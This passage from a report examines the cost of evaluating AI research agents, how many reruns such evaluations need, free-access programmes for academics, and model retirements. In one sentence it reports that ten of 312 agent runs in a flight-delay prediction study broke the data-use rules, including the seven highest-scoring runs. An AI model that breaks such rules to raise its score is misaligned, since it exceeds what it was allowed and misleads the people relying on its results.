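Studies need more questions to detect smaller differences. If removing a component cut an agent's success rate from 25% to 5%, testing each version on 60 questions would detect the change about four times in five. If the drop were from 10% to 5%, detecting it as reliably would take more than 400 questions for each version. With an agent that costs $2.13 a question, that comparison would cost over $1,700. A team with a few hundred dollars can therefore show that one agent is much better than another, but it can rarely show which component made the difference.

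Preparing the test questions may cost more than running the agent on them. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent on 20 papers in each of ten academic fields. Its accuracy was 45% in finance and 66% in biology, with margins of error of 10 and 8 percentage points, so those two fields clearly differ. Most of the other fields' scores are too close to rank. Halving the margins would take about 800 papers and cost $1,400 in API fees for that agent. It would also take at least several hundred hours of expert work, since two specialists annotated each paper independently and a third settled their disagreements.

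A smaller test can save money with little effect on the result if the team first checks that it is large enough. Huang and colleagues cut their test from 720 requests to 144 after analysing how large it needed to be. Running and grading all 16 agents on the full set would have cost about $8,500 instead of $1,700.

### When the budget changes the result

Spending limits can change which model scores highest, as well as widen the margin of error. Ye and colleagues ran each model with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages, where each message is a step in which the agent uses a tool or reads a result. At 15 messages, GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, answered 21.7% of questions correctly, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 50 messages, Opus answered 41.2% correctly, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5 nano.

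Opus used nearly six times as many tokens at the higher limit, while GPT-5 nano used only a third more. A laboratory that could afford only the shorter runs would have concluded that GPT-5 nano, the cheaper model, was better at the task. This would have been correct for that budget but misleading about what the models can do. Ye and colleagues could show the reversal only because they paid for all three settings.

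But extra money does not always help. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours. When they doubled the budget of the best run on each paper, the results did not improve, and the agent used much of the extra time on repeated attempts. On average, it used only $4.31 of its $10 allowance on the main part of each task, so the spending cap was probably not its main constraint.

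The small number of runs was a more serious limit. The agent beat the strongest existing method in one of 15 runs. If all 15 were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. Three runs on the same paper are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Another 15 runs at the average cost would have cost about $65 in model calls but taken up to 180 hours on the graphics processor, so the price of model calls alone can make a study look easier to extend than it is.

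### What spending records miss

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes only from teams that finished and published a study. It omits doctoral students who priced an experiment and gave up, and laboratories that chose another subject because they could not get access to an agent. Published spending could therefore look modest either because the research is affordable or because people who could not afford it never started.

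Authors' affiliations are weak evidence of who can pay. Three of the five studies have authors at companies: Tencent (Huang and colleagues), Huawei (Guo and colleagues) and Tata Consultancy Services (Garikaparthi and colleagues). Allabadi and colleagues, who complain most about cost, all work at universities. So do most of Ye and colleagues, who disclosed the largest bill and whose universities and hospitals include Harvard and Mass General Brigham. Five papers are too few to show a pattern, and an affiliation doesn't show whether a grant, an employer or free credits paid for the work.

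The reasons authors give for their omissions also call for some caution, because cost is a convenient explanation for a small sample and readers can rarely check it. Allabadi and colleagues do not report their total spending, so nobody can work out how much more the full benchmark would have cost. GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model, and staff time or slow searches may have limited the study as much as API fees did. A paper that listed its budget, its spending and the price of each experiment it dropped would be much stronger evidence that cost had narrowed the research.

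## Evidence from surveys, researchers' accounts and free-access programmes

Surveys can include people who are missing from published spending records. Four surveys of researchers are relevant, but none included questions specifically about research agents, and three were mainly about hardware. They are evidence about the wider problem of paying for AI in academic work.

### What researchers say about cost

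Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, sent a questionnaire to the researchers behind 177 papers from a leading software engineering conference and got 57 responses. They asked what the researchers had spent on language models in the past year, who had paid, and what they expected for the next year. Of the respondents, 95% had used commercial models. When asked whether they could sustain the cost, 56% did not know and 9% said they could not. For open models, 38% did not know and one person said no.

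Nine per cent of 57 is five people, so the true share among such authors could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. Like the spending records, the sample leaves out researchers who never found the resources for a study, because everyone in it had published at a top conference. The questions were about past spending and future expectations, so the answers don't show how many people had scaled back or dropped an experiment.

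Respondents had spent between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in a year. Huang and colleagues paid $2.13 per report for OpenAI's agent. At that price, $200 would buy about 94 reports and $50,000 would buy more than 23,000. A laboratory that spent $200 a year could run a small test once, but it could not repeat a large one.

Software engineers increasingly use paid models despite worries about cost. Williams and colleagues found at least one commercial model in 10 of the 32 relevant papers from 2023 and in 66 of the 90 from 2025. Only 18 of the 177 papers gave a cost in money, so readers can rarely tell how much the researchers spent on these models.

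In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors about the graphics processors used for 312 papers. They could compare the survey with the published text for 140 papers, and in 65 of these the author had used more processors than the paper reported. Respondents suggested that some of the extra use was for experiments they had left out. This fits Huang and colleagues' accounts, in which discarded work made the project much more expensive than the published total.

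Academics are short of hardware too. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four graphics processors at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. This shortage makes it harder to run open-weight models and could push researchers towards proprietary agents, which they can call through an API without local graphics processors.

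The main evidence against a serious cost barrier comes from an older survey, conducted when a national AI resource for the US was still a proposal. *Resource Democratization* reports that more than 500 AI researchers were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power, with few differences between universities and companies. The survey team told AIhub that academics with little computing power had already settled into subfields and projects that needed less of it.

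If that explanation is right, surveys that measure concern will understate the barrier, because academics who have changed research topics no longer notice it. But the explanation is hard to test, because low concern could equally mean that most academics never wanted to do the expensive work. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask academics which projects they would take on if the models were free.

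### Who uses paid models

Publication records provide evidence that does not depend on researchers' accounts of their budgets. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those published since 2023, 48% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

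Dong and colleagues compared three types of model and found that the use of closed models had the weakest relationship with national income. Use would be expected to rise with income if price were keeping poorer countries out. The relationship was much stronger for open-weight language models, where a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a GDP per capita 20% to 33% higher. They suggest that the difference arises because a paid API needs no investment in local computers. Williams and colleagues' respondents had spent $3,000 to $40,000 on hardware for open models in a year, while a researcher can start using an API for a few dollars.

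The pattern across institutions is similar. Dong and colleagues measured it with the Gini index, which is 0 when every institution has an equal share of the use and approaches 1 when a single institution has all of it. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, roughly the same as for small open-weight models, but it was still 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters. Use of these large open-weight models, the most likely substitutes for the best proprietary ones, is therefore spread less evenly across institutions than use of proprietary models.

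This is good evidence that price does not shut researchers in poorer countries out of closed models altogether. It is much weaker evidence about access to research agents, because Dong and colleagues counted whether a paper used a closed model but not how much it used. A team could use GPT-4o in every paper it publishes and still be unable to pay for five runs of a deep research agent.

Factors other than cost also influence these figures. France, a rich country, had the lowest closed-model share (25%) of the 20 countries and regions with the most papers. In China and Hong Kong, open-weight models led closed ones by 12 to 13 percentage points, which could reflect restrictions on service, cost, or a preference for models made in China. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), citing research from 2023, attributes the lower availability of GPT-4 in lower- and middle-income countries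 to poor internet access, weak infrastructure and censorship, which lower prices would not remove.

### Grant rules and individual accounts

Some researchers have money they are not allowed to spend on AI models. In October 2026, the AI researcher David Pfau relayed that a university would not let researchers spend grant money on tokens. This second-hand account of one university suggests that such rules exist but does not show how common they are.

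A researcher in that position needs another source of funds, and new grants are slow and uncertain. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. When Williams and colleagues asked how people planned to pay for commercial models, research grants made up only 36% of the answers. University support made up 26%, help from industry, such as free credits, 24%, and the researcher's own money 12%.

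baronca, in *The Subscription Gap*, gives a personal account of the difference between colleagues who pay for AI and those who don't. The essay lists fewer usage limits among the advantages of paying and argues that polished slides and grant proposals will become the norm once they are easy to produce. This concerns academics who use AI for everyday work. It gives no direct evidence about studies of research agents, although the same subscription often has to serve both purposes.

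### What companies and governments offer

In July 2026, OpenAI responded to the complaint about price with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme will give free access to 10,000 researchers at first and to 100,000 through 2027. They get the company's best models in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, with higher usage limits and "expanded" deep research.

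Each participant gets a year of access roughly equivalent to the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. At that price, the access is worth $2,400 per person and $240 million for all 100,000, though it presumably costs OpenAI less to provide.

The US government's main programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, data and model credits contributed by government agencies and companies. NSF had counted more than 800 research projects by September 2026, when it began turning the pilot into a permanent service. Bruch (2026) puts the award for running the new operations centre at $35 million over five years.

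The table lists what some of the companies promised for the pilot, according to NSF and FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*.

| Company | Contribution | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
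| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models including OpenAI's | Broad, including trustworthy AI and health care |
| Google | Licences for its Colab notebooks, Kaggle resources and help with competitions | Broad |

OpenAI's $1 million contribution comes closest to meeting the needs of people who evaluate research agents. It would pay for about 88 projects at the $11,364 that Ye and colleagues spent on their benchmark, which is a substantial number for one speciality but small for a national programme. Anthropic's offer would cover a study of research agents only if the study also concerned climate change, and Google's contribution included no credits for its models.

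API credits were still available through the NAIRR Pilot in early 2026. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide by UCR Research Computing for staff at the University of California, Riverside, lists credits for OpenAI and Anthropic. But donors can stop contributing. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), a talk by one of the pilot's staff, lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

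### A free account compared with API credit

OpenAI's announcement does not mention API credit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) treats the API as a separate paid product that participants or their colleagues might later buy. Since a ChatGPT subscription does not cover API use, participants who run experiments through the API will probably still have to pay for it.

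The free account therefore has the same limits for research as the paid website, including the vague model label and the incomplete trace. OpenAI gives no figure for the "expanded" quota. If it matched the April 2025 Pro quota of 125 standard reports a month, running BrowseComp once would take nearly the whole year of access.

A smaller study would fit within these limits. In three months, a team with one account could produce 300 reports by running 60 questions five times each. A participant can invite up to four collaborators, and five accounts would finish the 300 reports within a month, although the collaborators would need to check that their accounts behave alike. Someone would still have to enter every question by hand. Such access would be a real improvement for a team like Allabadi and colleagues', which did not test ChatGPT's agent.

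API credit from NAIRR solves more of the problem because it pays for programmed runs through the API, which provides fuller records and dated snapshots. Dahan's list of example projects includes benchmarking existing models, so studies that compare agents appear to qualify. NAIRR also requires researchers to make their results openly available, which helps a second team trying to reproduce the work.

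Its start-up grants also make it much easier to estimate a study's cost in advance, because a team can use one to measure how many tokens an agent needs before requesting a larger amount. The grants last up to three months, cover a single resource, and are reviewed within two weeks.

Full applications take longer. According to Dahan, a decision takes up to three months and setting up access takes another one to three weeks, after which the team has 12 months to use the resources. OpenAI's deep research snapshots lasted only about 13 months, so a team that applied on the first day and faced the longest wait would have had about nine months to use them. A second team that read the resulting paper and then applied for its own credits could easily have been too late.

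Free credit also does not ensure that researchers record which model version they used. In Dong and colleagues' audit, only 14% of 56,359 mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. API users often could have named a dated version but did not. Journals and conferences could fix this part of the problem without help from the companies.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that closed models in their current state are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or studying their internal workings. It points to two free services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the US and its European counterpart, that let researchers examine the internal states of open-weight models. These services may be more useful than ChatGPT accounts for studying how language models work in general, but they cannot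 show how well ChatGPT's deep research performs, because that requires access to the product itself. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that newly released models are sometimes the object of study and not just a tool.

### Who is left out

OpenAI's programme is open to researchers at selected degree-granting colleges and universities "with a high level of research activity", which excludes independent researchers and most teaching-focused colleges. Collaborators must also verify their affiliation, and they count towards the total number of accounts. If every approved researcher invited four colleagues, the first 10,000 accounts would cover only 2,000 groups.

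The universities that qualify for free access are often the ones that can already pay. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of US computing departments in which research spending at the 90th percentile grew by about 60% in the latest year, to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. A free Pro account saves a well-funded laboratory $2,400, but it might determine whether a researcher at a small college could do the study at all.

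NAIRR has wider eligibility rules within the US. Dahan describes it as open to academic and non-profit organisations of any size, and most of its resources do not require US citizenship. But everyone on a project must work through an eligible US-based organisation, so a university in Brazil or Kenya cannot use it on its own. OpenAI's programme extends beyond the US, and one of its first participating institutions is the École normale supérieure in France.

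Open eligibility may not lead to equal use. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of US research universities made up about 71% of users of shared national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Those universities also do more research, so the figures do not prove that others were shut out. Lack of information may contribute to unequal use, since Government Technology reports that researchers do not always understand what NAIRR offers or how it applies to their work.

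### Depending on the company under study

OpenAI argues that advanced AI should benefit more than a handful of companies and wealthy laboratories, and that it should supply the tools while scientists choose the problems. A website account with training and support may suit most scientists, who want to use an agent rather than measure its performance. OpenAI estimates that 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, 13 times the number of free accounts it plans to give out.

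OpenAI also has commercial reasons for offering free accounts. SiliconANGLE notes that colleagues of the first participants may buy subscriptions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, argues that OpenAI can afford the giveaway because models are becoming cheaper to run. The accounts are still useful to the people who get them, but OpenAI may stop offering free access when demand rises, even if it can afford to offer it this year.

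According to Axios, the programme is aimed at mathematics and the sciences broadly, not at people who study AI itself, many of whom want model weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding weights helps prevent misuse. That argument has some force for weights, which a company cannot take back after release, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold exact version numbers, full traces or quotas.

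Free access can also weaken a study's independence. Applicants to OpenAI's programme must describe their research and intended use, and the company decides whom to approve. A researcher whose laboratory relies on the account has a reason to avoid offending the company that renews it. Authors should disclose this conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that OpenAI has turned critics away. OpenAI reserved its offer of up to $1 million in credits through NAIRR for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, where the findings may well be unwelcome to the company.

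NAIRR partly separates applicants from the companies that provide resources, because outside reviewers select the proposals. A committee then matches the successful proposals to resources, and Dahan says it includes a representative of every provider. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to stay hidden from the companies. A team that needs OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's agent cannot do this, so the company may learn about the evaluation before it starts. A team that bought API access with an ordinary research grant would not have to show the company its proposal, but this would be possible only at a university whose rules let grants pay for tokens.

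## Evidence from repeated runs and attempted replications

Free accounts and credits can pay for a second run of an experiment, but it may not give the same result. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tested this by rerunning published software engineering experiments that had used OpenAI's models. None of these experiments tested a research agent, but all relied on a company's API in the same way.

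### Five reruns from 85 papers

The team started with 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024, all of which reported experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of the 18 were usable. The team repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results.

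| Task in the original paper | Reruns | Approximate cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code between programming languages | 15 | $450 | Published success rates of 79.9% and 85.5%; best reruns 56% and 55% |
| Summarising code | 30 | $30 | No published figure within range |
| Writing search patterns (regular expressions) | 30 | $30 | 5 of 26 figures within range |
| Finding security flaws in code | 30 | $36 | About two thirds of figures within range |
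| Parsing log files | 30 | $40 | 25 of 32 figures within range |

Angermeir and colleagues judged the first three studies not reproducible and the last two partly reproducible. Money was not the main obstacle, since the reruns cost about $590 in total, although the team ran only part of the code-translation experiment to stay within its budget.

A figure that passed this test was not always closer to the original than one that failed. In the study of security flaws, one measure of accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 reruns, so a wide range of published values would have passed. The log-parsing results varied so little, from 0.896 to 0.902, that a published score of 0.881 failed.

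### Missing code, retired models and chance

Most of the papers failed because of missing code, data or details, not because of anything to do with OpenAI. Of the 85, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 left out too much for the team to fill the gaps. Eight did not name the model they had used.

Of the 13 papers that looked complete but could not be rerun, 12 had problems such as missing scripts, conflicting software versions and faulty code. Three of the 13 depended on models that were no longer available, and one of these three had no other listed problem except a discontinued external service. The other ten papers would have failed even if OpenAI had kept every model in service.

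This count probably understates the effect of retiring models. When a paper has no code, the rerun fails before anyone discovers that the model is gone, so better shared materials would reveal more failures caused by retired models. The papers were also only about a year old when the team tested them.

Retired models caused more problems among the five studies that ran. The study of code summaries relied mainly on a model that OpenAI later withdrew, and only one of its three models was still available. On that model, the paper's proposed method still beat the standard one for Java but did worse for Python and PHP, so a team with access to only this model would have reached a different conclusion about the method.

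Poor records made it harder to find the cause of a mismatch. In three of the five studies, the authors had not recorded the exact model version, and in a fourth, the team used a newer version than the one the paper named. The log-parsing study used a fixed model version and its results came closest to being reproduced, but five studies are too few to establish a link between fixing the version and reproducibility. Angermeir and colleagues found no feature of a study that was reliably associated with reproducibility.

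In the code-translation study, none of the 15 reruns came close to the published rates, so chance cannot explain the gap. The team may have used a different version of GPT-4 from the original study, or the gap may have come from the software environment, which they had to build themselves. They could not tell which because they did not have the original version number.

ACM's badges also did not identify the papers whose artifacts would run. ACM requires artifacts with its "reusable" badge to be complete, documented and working, but about a year after the conferences, the artifacts of eight of the 16 papers with that badge did not meet this standard. Most authors had not changed their files, so the reviewers may have missed some of the problems. The badge also covers only the materials, not the results.

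### Identical runs of the same agent

To isolate the effect of chance, a study has to keep everything else the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks. Each combination was run ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely one.

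The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that runs a model rounds its calculations slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how it groups requests. The zero setting also cut one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Small differences early in a run can determine the outcome. In one example at temperature zero, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

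Results on individual tasks varied more than the average scores suggest. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a typical run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. A second team would therefore be more likely to match the benchmark score than to repeat a particular reported success.

Variation can also come from the test's setup. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which ran up to 64 trials per question, lists time limits and retry rules for failed requests among the causes. Allabadi and colleagues' agent ran out of time on a quarter of its questions, so a slow search service during a rerun could lower its score.

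*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports a more reassuring result. Over three full runs, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Grading the same runs three times produced about as much variation, and neither kind of variation changed the models' ranking. But in the grading test, the models averaged only 1.3 points apart and nearly tied at about 41.5% in one round, so three rounds are not enough to establish their ranking.

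Reproducibility also depends on the type of result. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared four runs of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar across runs. On one problem, however, success depended on an unusual reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. If the true chance of finding it is one half, a single rerun will miss it half the time, and three reruns will all miss it one time in eight. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the original discovery was false.

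### When the agent draws a conclusion or searches the web

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents reached the same research conclusion from the same data. Each agent received simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors, built a forecasting model, and had to decide whether the model would beat the historical average. The agents worked offline, so search results could not affect the outcome.

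Liu ran each agent three times on 40 datasets. Two runs of the same agent disagreed on 12% of datasets for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. If a paper reported a single run of Terra, an identical rerun would therefore disagree with it on about one dataset in five.

Changing one sentence of the prompt had a larger effect. In a separate experiment, Opus predicted success on 32% of datasets when the prompt included a statement that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and on 61% when it instead included a statement that earlier research had found a real signal. Some proprietary agents, including ChatGPT's deep research, rewrite the user's request. If the company changed how its agent does this, the results could shift by more than chance would explain, and researchers might not know why.

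Web search makes repetition even harder. *DR Tulu* reports a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice. Nearly simultaneous searches shared an average of 7.7 of their top ten results, while searches a week apart shared 6.0. After a week, only 2.9 results were in the same position, which matters for an agent that opens the highest-ranked links first.

In the same appendix, two full runs of GPT-4.1 with web search on 300 multi-step factual questions gave different final answers in 29.3% of cases. Grading varied much less. When an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's answers) graded the same answers twice, the scores were 67.7% and 66.3%. Changing the tool used to open web pages changed DR Tulu's score by no more than one point on any of four benchmarks.

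Open-ended reports vary far more than short answers. Pykälä and Kaski collected ten reports that Google's agent wrote in answer to the same cybersecurity prompt. The median report cited 79 web pages, and the overlap between a typical pair works out at one or two pages. The reports overlapped more in what they discussed. Each named roughly 160 entities, such as organisations, products and hacking groups, and a typical pair shared about 35 of them.

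Hacking groups and countries recurred most often, while security products and techniques rarely did. Even the tenth report added many new names. Some of this variation is harmless, because different pages can support the same claim and a broad topic allows many good reports. The exact figures are uncertain, since Pykälä and Kaski used language models to extract and match the names and did not fully check the results. They also tested only one prompt. But a researcher who used a single report as a survey of security products would have missed most of the products that other runs found.

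Pykälä and Kaski could not trace the differences to a particular part of Google's agent. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) could trace such differences in the agent they studied because they controlled its code. They divided each step into writing a search query, summarising the results and reasoning from the summary, and treated the search results as fixed. They raised the temperature for one part at one step and kept the rest of the agent as predictable as possible.

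| Part with added randomness | Chance that two runs give different answers: added at step 1 | Added at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | 37% | 36% |
| Summarising the results | 58% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 59% | 32% |

Randomness in summarising and reasoning did the most harm at the start, when later steps could build on it. Zhai and colleagues therefore gave the agent's summaries and reasoning a fixed structure and combined several versions of its early search queries. Together these changes reduced variation by 22% on average without making the answers less accurate. Google or OpenAI could try the same changes on their own agents, but outside researchers cannot do so.

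### The cost of enough repeats

The number of repeats a study needs depends on how much the scores vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A common approximation is:

Runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation of the scores / difference to detect)²

The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments was 1.5 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs of each to detect a one-point gain.

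Huang and colleagues paid $307 for one run of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research on their 144 requests. The table multiplies that price by the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues used 500 tasks, and scores on a smaller test normally vary more, so the last two columns adjust for the difference in size.

| Difference to detect | Runs per agent | Cost | Runs adjusted for 144 requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
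| 5 points | 2 | $614 | 5 | $1,535 |
| 2 points | 9 | $2,763 | 32 | $9,824 |
| 1 point | 36 | $11,052 | 125 | $38,375 |

These costs are only illustrative, because they rely on variation measured in coding agents that either passed or failed each task. Huang and colleagues' coverage scores may vary less between runs, although web search could make them vary more. The table also leaves out grading, which costs about $39 a run. Comparing two equally expensive agents would double the cost.

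Even the unadjusted cost of detecting a one-point gain is more than three times the $3,309 that Huang and colleagues spent on their entire published study of 16 agents. A university group could more easily afford to test for a five-point difference. Gains of two or three points reported from a single run are the most doubtful, since chance alone can produce them. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeat runs are a burden for academic groups like theirs but argue that acting on false results is a greater burden in the long run.

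Running the same 144 requests 36 times would give a precise score for those requests, but the agent might do better or worse on others. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between repeating requests and adding new ones. Repeating them is better for checking a published score on a particular test, while adding new ones shows more about the agent's general ability.

Quotas on a subscription website would also slow repeated runs. Under ChatGPT's April 2025 Pro quota, nine runs of 144 requests each would take more than ten months, and 36 runs would take about three and a half years. The agent and the web could change in that time, so the team could not easily tell whether differences between runs came from those changes or from chance.

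### Open-weight agents vary too

Bjarnason and colleagues used only open-weight models, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found that results varied more between identical runs of the same open-weight agent than between different agents. This variation might therefore seem to have little to do with proprietary access.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents try to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. In the main experiment, they paired each of three harnesses with each of two open-weight models and ran each pairing 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight as riskier than one that left on time. The average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a single pairing, 0.0107. When two harnesses were compared on the same model using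 three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Telling harnesses apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Liu's open-weight agent, which ran Qwen3-32B locally, was even less consistent. All three of its runs agreed on only 30% of the datasets, so two runs would disagree about 47% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses. This shows that a downloadable model does not guarantee a repeatable result. It does not show that openness makes agents less consistent, because Qwen3-32B was also much worse at the task than the commercial models.

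Even a system built on an open-weight model may change if another company runs the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used hosted models and recorded their names, but the hosts did not disclose which build handled each request. A host can change the build, or the way it routes requests, without changing the model's name. Researchers can rule this out only by storing the weights and running the model on their own hardware, but many academics lack the graphics processors to do that for large models.

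Openness makes repeated runs cheaper. Huang and colleagues paid $1.79 for one run of 144 requests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, so 36 runs would cost about $64. Grading the reports would add about $1,400, but the total would still be far below the $11,052 for OpenAI's agent before grading. A team can also store the search results and change one part of the agent at a time, as Zhai and colleagues did. This does not remove random variation between runs, but it lets the team measure the variation and find its sources.

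By publishing a proprietary agent's output, researchers can let others check some results without rerunning the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published every program their agents delivered. When they retrained some of these programs from scratch, the scores matched to within about 0.0002, even though a new agent run might have produced a different program. They also inspected the code and found that ten of the 312 runs had broken the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. For a deep research agent, the equivalent is to publish every report and any traces. The scripts in Liu's replication package, which was not yet public in November 2026, rebuild the tables from saved transcripts with no new API charges.

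Saved runs also help researchers distinguish chance variation from a change in the agent. OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only under undated names, so Liu repeated the original test alongside a later experiment in case the models had changed. On datasets with no real signal, Sol's rate of false claims went from 16% to 20% and Terra's from 44% to 41%, which gave no sign of a large change. This check works only while the company still offers the model. After a shutdown, later teams cannot tell from a single published score how much the agent varied. If they have stored copies of an open-weight model, they can rerun it and measure the variation themselves.

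## Cases of research agents that were withdrawn or changed

Once a company withdraws an agent, even a well-funded team can no longer repeat a run. The best-documented case is o3 Deep Research, because both OpenAI and a team that tested the agent published their dates.

### The last two days of o3 Deep Research

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the two deep research snapshots in its API, o3-deep-research and the smaller o4-mini-deep-research, both dated 26 June 2025. It shut them down on 23 July. Huang and colleagues collected their o3 Deep Research reports for DRBench Pro on 21 and 22 July, the last two days before the shutdown. Their paper is dated 13 October, nearly 12 weeks after the agent was removed from the standard API, so no reader could rerun that part of the comparison.

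OpenAI followed its policy of giving users of deep research models at least three months' notice. That is long enough to finish an experiment, but Huang and colleagues took almost that long just to get from collecting the reports to publishing the paper.

OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute. Huang and colleagues also tested that model with web search, and its reports covered 47.8% of the expected knowledge, against 49.5% for o3 Deep Research. The differences were larger in some subjects. On depth, Sol scored 9.5 points higher in finance and 8 points lower in travel, but each subject had only six requests, with one report for each, so some of this is probably chance. A second team could use Sol to check whether a broad conclusion still holds. But if the team got a different score, it could not tell whether the original score was wrong or the change of agent caused the difference.

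Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the reports, and that model is no longer available either. On 18 September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, so a team new to those models could not have used the same judge through Google's API even on the day the paper appeared. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which collects companies' announcements. A team that now pays to regrade the saved reports may get scores from a different judge without seeing an error message.

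### How much notice companies give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and at least three months' for specialised variants such as deep research models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI does not guarantee this or list a price for it.

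OpenAI does not always appear to meet the six-month standard. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although it does not label these models as previews or specialised variants, and it gave no reason for the shorter period.

Google gives less warning for its research agents because it releases them as previews. The minimum notice for a preview model is two weeks, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. Google launched its first deep research agent for the API on 11 December 2025, announced its retirement on 8 October 2026 and set the shutdown for 23 October. The two replacements it recommends, both from April 2026, are also previews and could be withdrawn just as quickly.

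In the autumn 2024 version of *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised six months' notice before retiring most public models, but the minimum in its current *Model deprecations* is 60 days. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, which is more useful to researchers for planning than the notice period. Claude Opus 5, the highest scorer on DRBench Pro, should stay in service until at least 24 July 2027. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude and set their own schedules, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there.

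Perplexity does not appear to publish a minimum notice period for withdrawing models. UiPath's *Release notes* list three of Perplexity's older search models as unavailable by July 2025. According to LLM Reference's *Sonar Reasoning*, Perplexity removed another in December 2025, less than a year after releasing it. Its research agent has an undated name, sonar-deep-research, so a paper that gives only this name does not identify the version used.

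| Company | Stated minimum notice | Recent case | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three months for deep research models | o3-deep-research | Three months |
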